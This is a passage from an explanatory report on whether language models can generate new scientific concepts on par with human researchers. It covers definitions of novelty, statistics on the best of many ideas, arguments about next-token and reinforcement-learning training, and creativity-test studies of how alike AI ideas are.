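# Can AI Produce New Concepts as Well as Human Researchers? The Evidence and How to Measure It

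## What counts as a new concept, and what AI is compared with

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue a passage. People use them to answer questions, write software and help with research. Since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, people have disagreed about whether these models can also produce scientific ideas and concepts that nobody had before, and do it as well as human researchers. They disagree partly about the evidence, but a good deal of the dispute arises because they often mean different things by "new" and by "as well as".

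In early 2025 Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, wrote that language models had never done anything important. He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero" novel connections in any area of science, despite having memorised more than any human could. Abram Demski, a fellow researcher, quoted the claim that February on the forum LessWrong and asked readers for counterexamples.

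The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had raised much the same puzzle in August 2023, when he interviewed Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel said that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much as the models have would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries and admitted that he had no real answer. He guessed that the models already had enough knowledge, especially in biology, but lacked the skill to put the facts together. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) reprinted the question in February 2025 and added that Patel had still received no good answers.

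Demski had heard of one possible example but called it a rumour. A chemist who could not get a step of a synthesis to work asked a language model, which gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a modified set-up that fixed it. The chemist then searched for the same advice in print and found nothing, though it could still have been in the model's training text. When another reader asked what would count, Wyeth replied that the standard was "conceptual knowledge production" and that a proof of any open conjecture would qualify, so long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose.

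Those are two standards, and models have since met the easier one. They have solved open problems that mathematicians had posed for their own reasons, including one that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks, according to his note quoted in Willison (2026). The claim of "precisely zero" is therefore no longer tenable. It is still unclear what kind of novelty the models produce, how often they produce it for a given number of attempts, and how much of the work they do without human guidance.

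The steering is hard to measure. One reply to Demski described a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez in which language models contributed an interesting conjecture and a more elegant proof than the mathematicians' own. The models also wrote many wrong proofs, and the mathematicians picked out the good one by hand. The commenter thought it fairest to call the insight a joint product, since a mathematician working alone also comes up with half-formed ideas and discards most of them. Wyeth changed his view only slightly, partly because the humans had proved the result first.

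### Idea, result and concept

An idea is an untested proposal for research, such as a hypothesis or a method. A result is an established finding, such as a proved theorem or a confirmed experiment. A concept is a notion, method or way of framing a problem that others can reuse beyond the case that prompted it.

The structure of benzene was first an idea, then a result, and then a concept. Mid-nineteenth-century chemists thought organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, but benzene, with six carbons and six hydrogens, did not fit. August Kekulé's idea was that the string closes into a ring. It became a result as evidence accumulated, first from counts of the distinct compounds that chemists could make by replacing benzene's hydrogens, and much later from X-ray studies. The concept is the closed ring as a form that molecules can take, which chemists applied to many other substances. The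 cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, credits Kekulé's step with opening up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

Many ideas never lead to a result, and only some results yield a concept. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) argues that it is not especially difficult to produce a correct new finding by chaining together a few known facts, but that finding one that matters is hard. It distinguishes computational discoveries, such as the protein structures that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts, from conceptual ideas that a person can grasp from an explanation in words and then build on. It reports finding no case, as of June 2025, of a language model doing what Kekulé did when he proposed the ring structure of benzene.

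This makes testing difficult, because a reviewer can immediately judge whether a proposal looks new, and can often check a result within weeks, but it takes years to see whether other people reuse an idea. RAND points out that researchers' sense of what is interesting also depends partly on taste and fashion, so a panel's verdict on a new idea is at best a forecast of whether it will become a concept.

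### New to whom, and in what way

Psychologists usually call a product creative if it is both new and valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), this definition is so widespread that they call it the standard definition. Novelty is not enough, because a meaningless string of letters can be new. Some philosophers reject the value condition, since an ingenious instrument of torture may be creative without being good. Others add conditions on how the product was made. Several hold that only an agent can create, since a snowflake may be unique and beautiful without being creative. A strict version of that rule could exclude every machine, whatever its output, so it seems better to judge the product when comparing scientific work. The condition that the maker must not have copied the product is harder to drop, because language models have absorbed so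 much text.

An idea can be new to the person who has it or new in history. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is psychologically creative because it is surprising, valuable and new to her, but it isn't historically creative because Shakespeare had the thought first. Anything new in history is also new to its maker, so Boden treats psychological creativity as more basic and as the kind to study to understand how minds come up with ideas.

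The distinction is harder to apply to language models. "New to the model" has to mean something like "absent from the training text and not derivable from it by trivial rewording", and outsiders rarely have the training text to search. A model may repeat a remark from an obscure thesis, which a panel of specialists then mistakes for an original thought. It may also independently reach a finding that a laboratory has made but not yet published. Such a finding is new to the model but not to history, so it is strong evidence of what the model can do but adds nothing to science. Any claim of novelty therefore needs to include to whom the thing was new and how anyone established that.

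Boden also sorts creativity by how it works. In combinational creativity, people join familiar ideas in new ways, as when Niels Bohr likened the atom to the solar system. In exploratory creativity, they work within an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting, and look for untried ideas that its rules allow. In transformational creativity, they change the rules, which makes possible thoughts that the old rules excluded. Kekulé did this when he dropped the assumption that carbon chains are always open, as did the inventors of non-Euclidean geometry when they dropped Euclid's fifth axiom.

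Boden concedes that the border between exploring a conceptual space and transforming it is not sharp. Even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. She also holds that most of professional scientists' historically new work is exploratory. Even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rare transformations had opened. Requiring AI to produce something comparable to relativity therefore sets a standard that nearly every working scientist would not meet.

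In 2009 she ranked combination as the hardest kind for AI, because a program could pair ideas endlessly but lacked the knowledge to tell which pairs were valuable. Language models now have something like that knowledge. This makes Patel's question more forceful, because his example of the symptom and the cure is a clear case of combination, which wide knowledge should make easy.

### What "on par" can mean

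Suppose an AI system and a research group each propose ten ideas, and a perfect judge scores every idea from 1 to 10.

| | AI system | Research group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 9 |
| Average | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Best idea | 7 | 9 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.45 | 1.8 |

The AI system's ideas are clearly better on average, but its best idea is worse. For research the best idea usually matters more, because a laboratory pursues a few proposals and drops the rest. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010), a study of human groups inventing products, contrasts innovation with manufacturing. A factory would rather make a hundred good units than one superb unit and ninety-nine for scrap, but a firm seeking an innovation would rather have one outstanding idea and ninety-nine bad ones than a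 hundred good ones.

They treat generating ideas as repeated draws from a distribution of quality, so the expected quality of the best idea depends on the average, the spread and the number of draws. If quality follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n independent ideas has an expected score of μ + σ·m(n), where m(n) is about 1.54 for ten ideas, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. With the figures in the table, the expected best score is about 7.2 for ten ideas from the research group. For the AI system, it is about 6.7 for ten ideas, 7.1 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand. An AI system can therefore make up for a narrow spread by generating more ideas, which it can do cheaply.

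That conclusion depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the draws are independent. If the thousand ideas are variations on thirty themes, the system has made closer to thirty draws. The second is that quality follows a bell curve. The group's 9 is well above the 7.2 that the formula predicts, which may be luck or may mean that very good ideas are more common than a bell curve allows. If that is true of human ideas but not of the machine's, producing more ideas helps the machine much less.

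Someone also has to identify the best idea. If the research group cannot tell its 9 from its 5s and picks at random, its expected score is 4.4, and the AI system does better. Girotra and colleagues compared teams that worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone and then met. They measured quality with about 20 outside ratings for each idea and a survey of about 40 potential buyers. The groups that began alone produced roughly three times as many ideas in the same time, their ideas were better on average, and they were better at identifying their best ones. But both kinds of group were weak judges in absolute terms, so an AI system that ranked its own ideas only moderately well might judge them as well as these groups judged theirs.

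Cost further complicates the comparison. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern proposes a program that would draw random pairs of facts, prompt one model to connect them and prompt another to criticise the connection. Because nearly all pairs would yield nothing useful, he guesses that such a search could multiply the cost of using a model by up to twenty. Readers can't work out a success rate from an announced success unless they also know the number of attempts, which could be ten or ten million.

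The comparison also depends on which human work is used as the baseline. Boden passes on a warning from the AI pioneer Seymour Papert against the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of declaring that AI has failed because it cannot match the greatest minds, which most people cannot match either. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that for AI research he needs something that can speed up the thousand best experts, and that something better than the average human at every task does not help him. Papert's warning is relevant to whether a machine has a capacity at all, while Amodei's standard is more useful for judging whether it will change a field. An AI system could have the capacity years before it meets Amodei's standard.

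### The systems and how to compare their ideas

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from those before it, adjusting the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. After a very large number of these adjustments, they train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, so the model does not permanently learn from a conversation. It chooses each new token partly at random, so the same request can produce different ideas.

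A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem at length before it answers. Much of this training uses tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming problems that come with tests. The model writes out many attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Nobody has an equally quick check for whether a concept will prove fruitful. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it search the literature, run code and read the results, over many steps toward a goal. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent can therefore test some of its own ideas.

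To compare thousands of ideas without reading them all, researchers often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b, treated as arrows in space:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

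The top line multiplies the matching entries and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5, so the similarity is 0.96, a close match. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top is zero, so the similarity is zero. Low similarity between an idea and all earlier papers suggests novelty. High similarity among a model's own ideas suggests homogeneity, the tendency of separately produced ideas to resemble one another. The measure reflects subject and wording more than importance, so "the carbon atoms in benzene form a chain" and "the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring" would probably score as very similar.

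## Theoretical arguments about whether language models can form new concepts

Some researchers think the way language models learn already settles whether they can form new concepts, so no tests are needed. Others accept that the models could do so in principle but disagree with one another about what holds them back.

### Learning from what people have already written

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that a language model cannot originate knowledge. Their reasoning has four steps:

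1. A language model learns which words tend to occur together in text that people have already written.
2. It has no other access to the truth, so it favours whatever the text repeats most often.
3. New knowledge begins with a belief that goes beyond the evidence, or against it, and that leads someone to run a new experiment.
4. A language model therefore cannot produce new knowledge, except by a random fluke.

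Felin and Holweg ask readers to imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. They expect it to dismiss Galileo's view as a delusion, because nearly all of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the cosmos. Their longer example is powered flight. The scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. In 1903, the year the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* estimated that success might take between one and ten million years. The Wrights persisted, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments to get the data they lacked. Felin and Holweg call this kind of gap between belief and evidence a "data-belief asymmetry". They think that a system built to reduce its prediction errors cannot have one.

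The step about repetition is the weakest. To predict text well, a model has to predict a minority's writing as well as the majority's. If a prompt contains half a page of Copernicus, the most probable continuation is more of his argument, no matter how many textbooks disagree with him. The 1633 model could therefore have set out the case for a moving Earth if prompted. It would have lacked a good reason to prefer that case, but so did most astronomers of the time, and the thought experiment compares the model only with Galileo. Felin and Holweg also admit that they chose the example of flight because the contrarians turned out to be right. Most beliefs that contradict the evidence are wrong. A model can produce thousands of contrarian hypotheses, but it is hard to find out which of them are true.

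Training models on checked outcomes weakens the claim that they have no access to the truth. Developers reward a reasoning model for a correct answer even if no one has written anything like it, and an agent can run an experiment and read the result. In a footnote, Felin and Holweg allow that future systems might replicate the human reasoning they describe. Their claim that a language model cannot solve new problems is now false, since models have proved open conjectures in mathematics. This argument is strongest for tasks with checkable answers and weaker for concepts.

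Another reply is that people recombine ideas too. Boden counts combination as one of the three kinds of creativity, and in *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) trace the same view to Einstein's "combinatory play" and to Arthur Koestler, who described creation as the joining of unconnected frames of thought. Whether something counts as recombination also depends on how small the parts are taken to be. Kekulé joined the idea of a chain of carbon atoms to the familiar idea of a closed loop, yet Boden treats his step as a transformation. At the level of words, almost every published theory rearranges old material. The claim that models can only recombine therefore rules out very little until someone specifies the parts. A more defensible claim is that models combine existing parts well but seldom make new ones, though this is a claim about frequency, which the training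 method alone does not establish.

### Predicting one token at a time

Even if recombination is enough, language models may learn to do it badly. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, illustrate the problem with a pun: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Its writer had to think of the punchline before choosing the shoes and the spies. A model in training sees the question before it predicts the last word, so it can get "sneakers" right by finding a word that goes with both shoes and spies, and it gets no practice at planning the punchline in advance. If creative leaps need this kind of hidden plan, models trained to predict the next token should need far more data to learn them and should copy their training examples more often.

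To test this, they built small artificial tasks in which a program can check originality exactly. In one, the training data come from a hidden network of parents, each with its own set of children. The model must produce two siblings followed by their parent, in combinations absent from the training data. With m parents and n children each, a learner that picks the parent first needs on the order of m·n examples, because it only has to learn which children belong to each parent. A learner that predicts the second sibling from the first needs on the order of m·n², because it has to learn the sibling pairs. For 100 parents with 50 children each, the first learner needs roughly 5,000 examples and the second roughly 250,000. In another task, the model must produce three points that are all connected to one another in a hidden network. In the remaining two, it must produce scrambled lists of links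 that can be rearranged into a circle or a line.

The score is the share of outputs that are valid, distinct and absent from the training data. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one version of Gemma, an open Google model with two billion weights, only to predict the next token. They trained another with an added objective, which was to predict all the tokens of an example at once without seeing the earlier ones. On the sibling and triangle tasks, the added objective raised the score nearly fivefold. Without it, the model failed mostly by repeating its training data. Much smaller models gained little or nothing from it. But a small diffusion model, which starts with every token masked and fills them in over several rounds, scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size.

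They also changed where the randomness comes from. Usually a program adds it when picking each token. They instead put a meaningless random string in front of every training example and gave the model new strings at test time. The outputs were varied and often original even when the program always picked the most probable token. They do not know why this works.

The results support a modest conclusion. Nagarajan and colleagues describe next-token training as inefficient and expect the gap to shrink as the training data grow. When they tried their method on summarising news articles, diversity rose only slightly, and only in larger models. All the toy tasks ask for new instances of a familiar pattern, so they do not test Boden's transformational creativity. A reasoning model can also write out a plan before it answers. That would remove the difficulty in the sibling task, since a model that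 names the parent first needs no hidden plan, but no ordering helps with the triangles. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that writing out thoughts is an efficient way to search a very large space, though they did not test this.

### Fixed weights and no background thought

Gwern argues that the problem arises after training, because a language model computes only when someone prompts it and its weights stay fixed. People often have an insight long after they have stopped working on a problem, and their brains stay active at rest, notably in a set of regions called the default mode network. Gwern compares the model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, and says he knows of no such person who produced a major novelty. Similarly, Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026), in *Discovery by Dreaming*, treat the way dreams splice together unrelated people and places as a source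 of insight, and they study recombination across domains in artificial memory.

The comparison with amnesia is inexact, because an agent can keep notes on what it has tried and reread them, which preserves some continuity within a project. Models with fixed weights have also solved open problems, so some new results don't require permanent learning. Permanent learning may matter more for a concept that takes years to develop.

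As a remedy, Gwern proposes a background search through random pairs of facts, which he calls a "day-dreaming loop". One model looks for a non-obvious connection between the two facts, such as an analogy, a contradiction, or the same problem in two fields. A second model, the critic, rates the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program then adds the best results to its store of facts, so that later draws can combine them with other facts.

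The loop relies on the assumption that judging an idea is easier than having one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than inventing it. The program would also be slow to run out of pairs to try, since a store of 10,000 facts contains about 50 million pairs and every idea it keeps adds about 10,000 more. Gwern cites a 2021 model by the economist Charles Jones in which recombining ideas sustains steady innovation even though people find the easy ideas first.

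The size of the search makes the critic's job difficult. Suppose that one pair in a million yields a valuable idea and that the critic wrongly approves one worthless idea in a thousand. The 50 million pairs would then contain about 50 valuable ideas, but the critic would also approve about 50,000 worthless ones, leaving someone to examine a thousand worthless ideas for each valuable one. Gwern does not estimate these rates. He bases his twentyfold cost on a guess about the human brain, and suggests that a good solution might cost a hundred times the model's normal cost for a task. Restricting the search to pairs that look relevant would be cheaper, but it might exclude the distant connections that matter most. He expects few ordinary users to pay, and thinks companies might instead use the ideas to train smaller, cheaper models.

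### Searching where researchers are unlikely to look

Artiles and colleagues use two learned scores to choose combinations of ideas, whereas Gwern would draw pairs at random. One score estimates whether a combination makes sense, and the other estimates whether existing researchers would be likely to think of it. They used a language model to break 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, then grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". Each candidate research direction combines three atoms, so there are 3,353,896 possible directions.

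The coherence score comes from a small network trained to predict the next atom in a paper from the others, so it is itself a kind of next-token predictor. A combination scores highly if its atoms seem likely to occur together in one paper. For the availability score, they trained a second network to match part of each researcher's published atoms to the rest of that person's work. A combination counts as available if it lies close to the work of several researchers, because a single generalist might cover almost anything. They then rank each combination S by

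F(S) = (1 − β)·C(S) + β·U(S)

where C is coherence, U is unavailability (both rescaled so that they are comparable) and β sets the balance between them. The program can rank every combination in under 15 minutes. The team took the top 300 at β = 0.7 and had Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, write each one up as a proposal.

To test the system, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt it from papers published before 2025 and checked its top 10,000 combinations against the 2,424 that appeared in papers in 2025. Using coherence alone, it found 762 of them, about 36 times as many as expected by chance, but most of these 762 had already occurred in earlier papers. Of the 1,411 combinations from 2025 that were new to the collection, it found 29, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to unavailability (β = 0.4) raised this to 40. At β = 0.6, close to the setting that produced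 the proposals, it found only 16, which is hardly better than chance. Artiles and colleagues reply that unusual directions may take longer than a year to appear. This is plausible, but it also means that the test does not yet support the most unusual suggestions.

The method produces variety. By one measure, its 300 combinations contained the equivalent of about 225 distinct ideas, compared with 56 when Claude chose atoms in 300 separate requests and 198 when it chose all 300 together. Other experiments have also found that AI ideas resemble one another. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave the method's ideas and Claude's the same average, 4.03, and gave random combinations 3.75. That gap is small given that there were only ten ideas per method. Claude wrote up all the proposals, so fluent writing may have raised the ratings of some poor combinations. The system also cannot create new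 atoms, so it searches more widely among existing concepts without adding to them.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

Reinforcement learning, which trains reasoning models on checked answers, was part of the reply to Felin and Holweg, but some researchers doubt that it adds anything the base model (the model before this training) did not already have. The model learns from its own attempts, so it depends on some of them succeeding. One common method compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every attempt fails, every score equals the average, so the problem provides no reward signal. The model would then learn least from the problems furthest beyond its ability.

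The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Take two problems, with invented success rates:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, success per attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, success per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

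Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning makes a model better on a single attempt, but that the base model solves more problems when both get many attempts, because it still occasionally finds answers that the trained model misses. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. They read samples of the reasoning to check that the base model wasn't just guessing. They concluded that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities, whereas copying from a stronger model can add new ones.

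Newer work supports them for ordinary training. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or answering correctly more reliably. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up on closer inspection. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three.

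The best evidence on the other side comes from an artificial setting where researchers can inspect every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on simple rules for rewriting strings of letters, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16. It had learned to merge rules. For example, where one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it went straight from "bae" to "a". It reused such shortcuts on later problems, so some of them come close to concepts in a small way. A model trained only to imitate its own successful attempts stopped improving early, because it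 also copied the invalid steps some of them contained. The main result also held for a four-billion-weight version of Qwen, an open Chinese model, on simplifying logic circuits.

Other experiments fall between the two positions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model answer competition mathematics problems but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model favour its own most probable answers did not recover the gain on these problems. So training changed few of the model's token choices, but greater confidence alone would not have led the base model to make the same changes.

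Researchers also disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills it has only practised separately. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on a number puzzle also solved puzzles whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain problems together only if the model had already seen some chained examples. That conflicts with an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions, f and g, learned to compute f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning alone.

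*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The outcome of training depends on whether the base model can carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete one. If it does both, training mostly makes success more frequent. If it can carry out the steps but almost never combines them, training can teach the combination if a few attempts succeed. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that performed every step reliably still failed to improve because they never produced a full solution. A modest number of worked examples fixed this. Cai and colleagues likewise gave models a few worked solutions from a teacher near the limit of their ability. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, though the new patterns came partly from the teacher.

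Even if training only makes answers the base model can already produce more likely, it could still lead to discoveries. Pass@k measures what is new relative to the base model, and an answer that isn't new to the model may still be new to people. Once in a hundred thousand attempts, a base model might produce a correct proof that nobody has written before. Training that raised the rate to one in ten would make the proof practical to find. The experiments mostly used models with at most 32 billion weights and problems whose answers people already knew, so they cannot show how often training leads to such discoveries.

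### What the arguments leave to measurement

None of these arguments rules out new concepts entirely. Felin and Holweg allow for flukes, Nagarajan and colleagues describe a need for more data, and Gwern describes a cost. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often models form new concepts. Theory does not provide that rate, because nobody can deduce from the training method what share of a model's combinations would be worth pursuing, or how often a critic would recognise them. Results from small models on toy tasks may also be a poor guide to the largest systems.

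The arguments offer even less evidence about human researchers. Felin and Holweg compare language models with Galileo and the Wright brothers, who succeeded, and not with the many researchers whose bold beliefs came to nothing. Nobody has measured pass@k for a working scientist. Finding out whether AI does as well as human researchers requires collecting ideas from both and judging them by the same standard.

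## General creativity tests and the sameness of AI ideas

Psychologists have long used creativity tests that give everyone the same task and score the answers by the same rule, and researchers have given these tests to language models. Most of these tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied answers to an open question. Two are standard in comparisons with AI.

In the alternate uses task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object. Heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group* gives the example of using a book as a doorstop, a fly swatter or a fire starter. *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials* describes a typical way of scoring the task. Participants had six minutes to list uses for a pen. Fluency was the number of uses they listed, and flexibility was the number of categories those uses fell into, so a long list of similar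 uses scored high on fluency but low on flexibility. Three raters also scored each use from 1 to 5 for originality.

The Divergent Association Task needs no raters. Participants name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, leaving out proper nouns and technical terms. A program looks up an embedding for each word and computes the distance between every pair, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The score is the average distance times 100:

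score = 100 × (sum of the distances between all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Researchers often use only the first seven words that the program recognises, which gives 21 pairs, as in *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity*. In a shorter example with invented distances, "cat" and "dog" are 0.24 apart, "cat" and "thimble" 0.86, and "dog" and "thimble" 0.85. The average is 0.65, so the score is 65. Replacing "dog" with "hurricane", which is 0.88 from "cat" and 0.90 from "thimble", raises the score to 88. The human participants in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* averaged 76.95, with a standard deviation of 6.13.

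### How models score against people

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the Divergent Association Task when it always chose its most probable next token.

A much larger study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, led from the Université de Montréal and published in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026, was less favourable to AI. It compared several models with 100,000 people. According to University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, language models beat people of average creativity, but highly creative people were clearly ahead, and the gap was widest for the top tenth. The Brighter Side of News' *Artificial intelligence can now beat average humans in creativity, study finds* adds that the more creative half of the participants outscored every model. This must refer to that half's average score,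 because a model that beats the average person would also beat someone just above the middle. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is higher than about 79% of people's scores, so the best model's typical score must be below that level. This doesn't fit with Chen and Ding's 96%, although both studies tested GPT-4. The studies used different samples of people and different model settings.

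Comparing a model's average with the top tenth of people is also somewhat unfair to the model. Researchers select the top tenth using the same scores they then compare, so some people are there through luck. A model's best answers out of many would also look better than its average. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, by Dawei Wang and colleagues, compares the upper ends of both distributions and still finds people ahead. It also finds that models are, on average, no more creative than a diverse sample of people. Results elsewhere conflict, and PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* reports that an analysis of 17 experiments found no consistent advantage for AI in producing original or useful ideas. This research mostly compares AI with ordinary volunteers, so even a clear win for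 AI would not show that it matches scientists.

A high score on the Divergent Association Task also may not require creativity. A program that draws nouns at random from a dictionary should do well, because most nouns have little to do with one another. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) used such a program as a baseline, along with one that exploits the scoring rule. They argue that the task captures only novelty, while the standard definition of creativity also includes appropriateness. When they took both into account, smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while advanced families gave more appropriate but less novel answers. They suspect that training models to be useful causes this shift.

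Other experiments test whether a model makes a good creative partner. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, Lai and Beaty studied 208 people, 136 in human pairs and 72 working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model behind ChatGPT. The partners did the alternate uses task and wrote short stories, taking turns to respond first. The apparent advantage of working with the model came mainly from its longer answers. People who worked with it gave less creative responses of their own than people in human pairs, and their joint ideas were no more original or diverse. The human pairs also worked better together as the session went on. A separate experiment, described in PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*, found that human pairs were more original than people using ChatGPT.

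Scoring answers individually cannot reveal another difference between the two groups in Lai and Beaty's experiment. The 68 human pairs consisted of 136 different people, whereas all 72 people in the other group had the same AI partner.

### Good ideas from a small pool

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 models and more than 100 people three standard creativity tests. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models matched or exceeded people on individual tasks, but that the models' answers closely resembled one another. Asking several different chatbots therefore produced less variety than asking several people.

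An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose an AI system draws every idea from 10 equally likely themes and a large group of people draws from 200. Ideas on the same theme are equally good, and quality across themes follows a bell curve. With K themes, n ideas cover an average of K·(1 − (1 − 1/K)^n) themes. Each new theme counts as one draw in the earlier formula for the best of several ideas.

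| | AI system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Themes covered by 100 ideas | 10 | 79 |
| Themes covered by 1,000 ideas | 10 | 199 |
| Expected best of 100 ideas | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Expected best of 1,000 ideas | 7.8 | 9.1 |

A judge comparing one human idea with one AI idea would prefer the AI idea about nine times out of ten. But the best human idea is better than the best AI idea, and the AI system gains almost nothing from producing more than a hundred ideas. Judges may also rate a hundred copies of the same AI idea as original if each judge sees only one copy.

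### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known large-scale attempt to measure homogeneity. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for a slogan or a product description. They then gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, sampled 50 answers to each request from each model, and computed the embedding similarity of every pair of answers.

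When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. With a sampling method meant to increase diversity, 61% of pairs of answers were still above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from a Chinese and an American company, used several identical phrases to advertise the same phone cases. Two other models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, but both belong to the Qwen family, which makes the match less surprising.

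Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed many of the original answers and found the evidence that AI answers are homogeneous weaker than it looked. A similarity of 0.8 is far above the roughly 0.1 for answers to unrelated requests, but two people discussing the same subject would also exceed 0.1. The reanalysis therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some homogeneity remained.

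They also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In the original data, 90% of the answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, with a long tail of other comparisons. The answers therefore clustered around one idea rather than two. Time was also among the topics with the least varied answers, out of the twelve they tried.

Jiang and colleagues did not give the requests to people, which is the most serious gap. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people's answers might cluster around it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but stopped because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

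### Two causes of sameness

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a human baseline. Deng, Brucks and Toubia asked 99 people to come up with ten fitness products each, and gave GPT-4o the same task in 99 separate sessions. They excluded anyone who spent more than a tenth of the time on other screens, to reduce the risk that participants had used AI.

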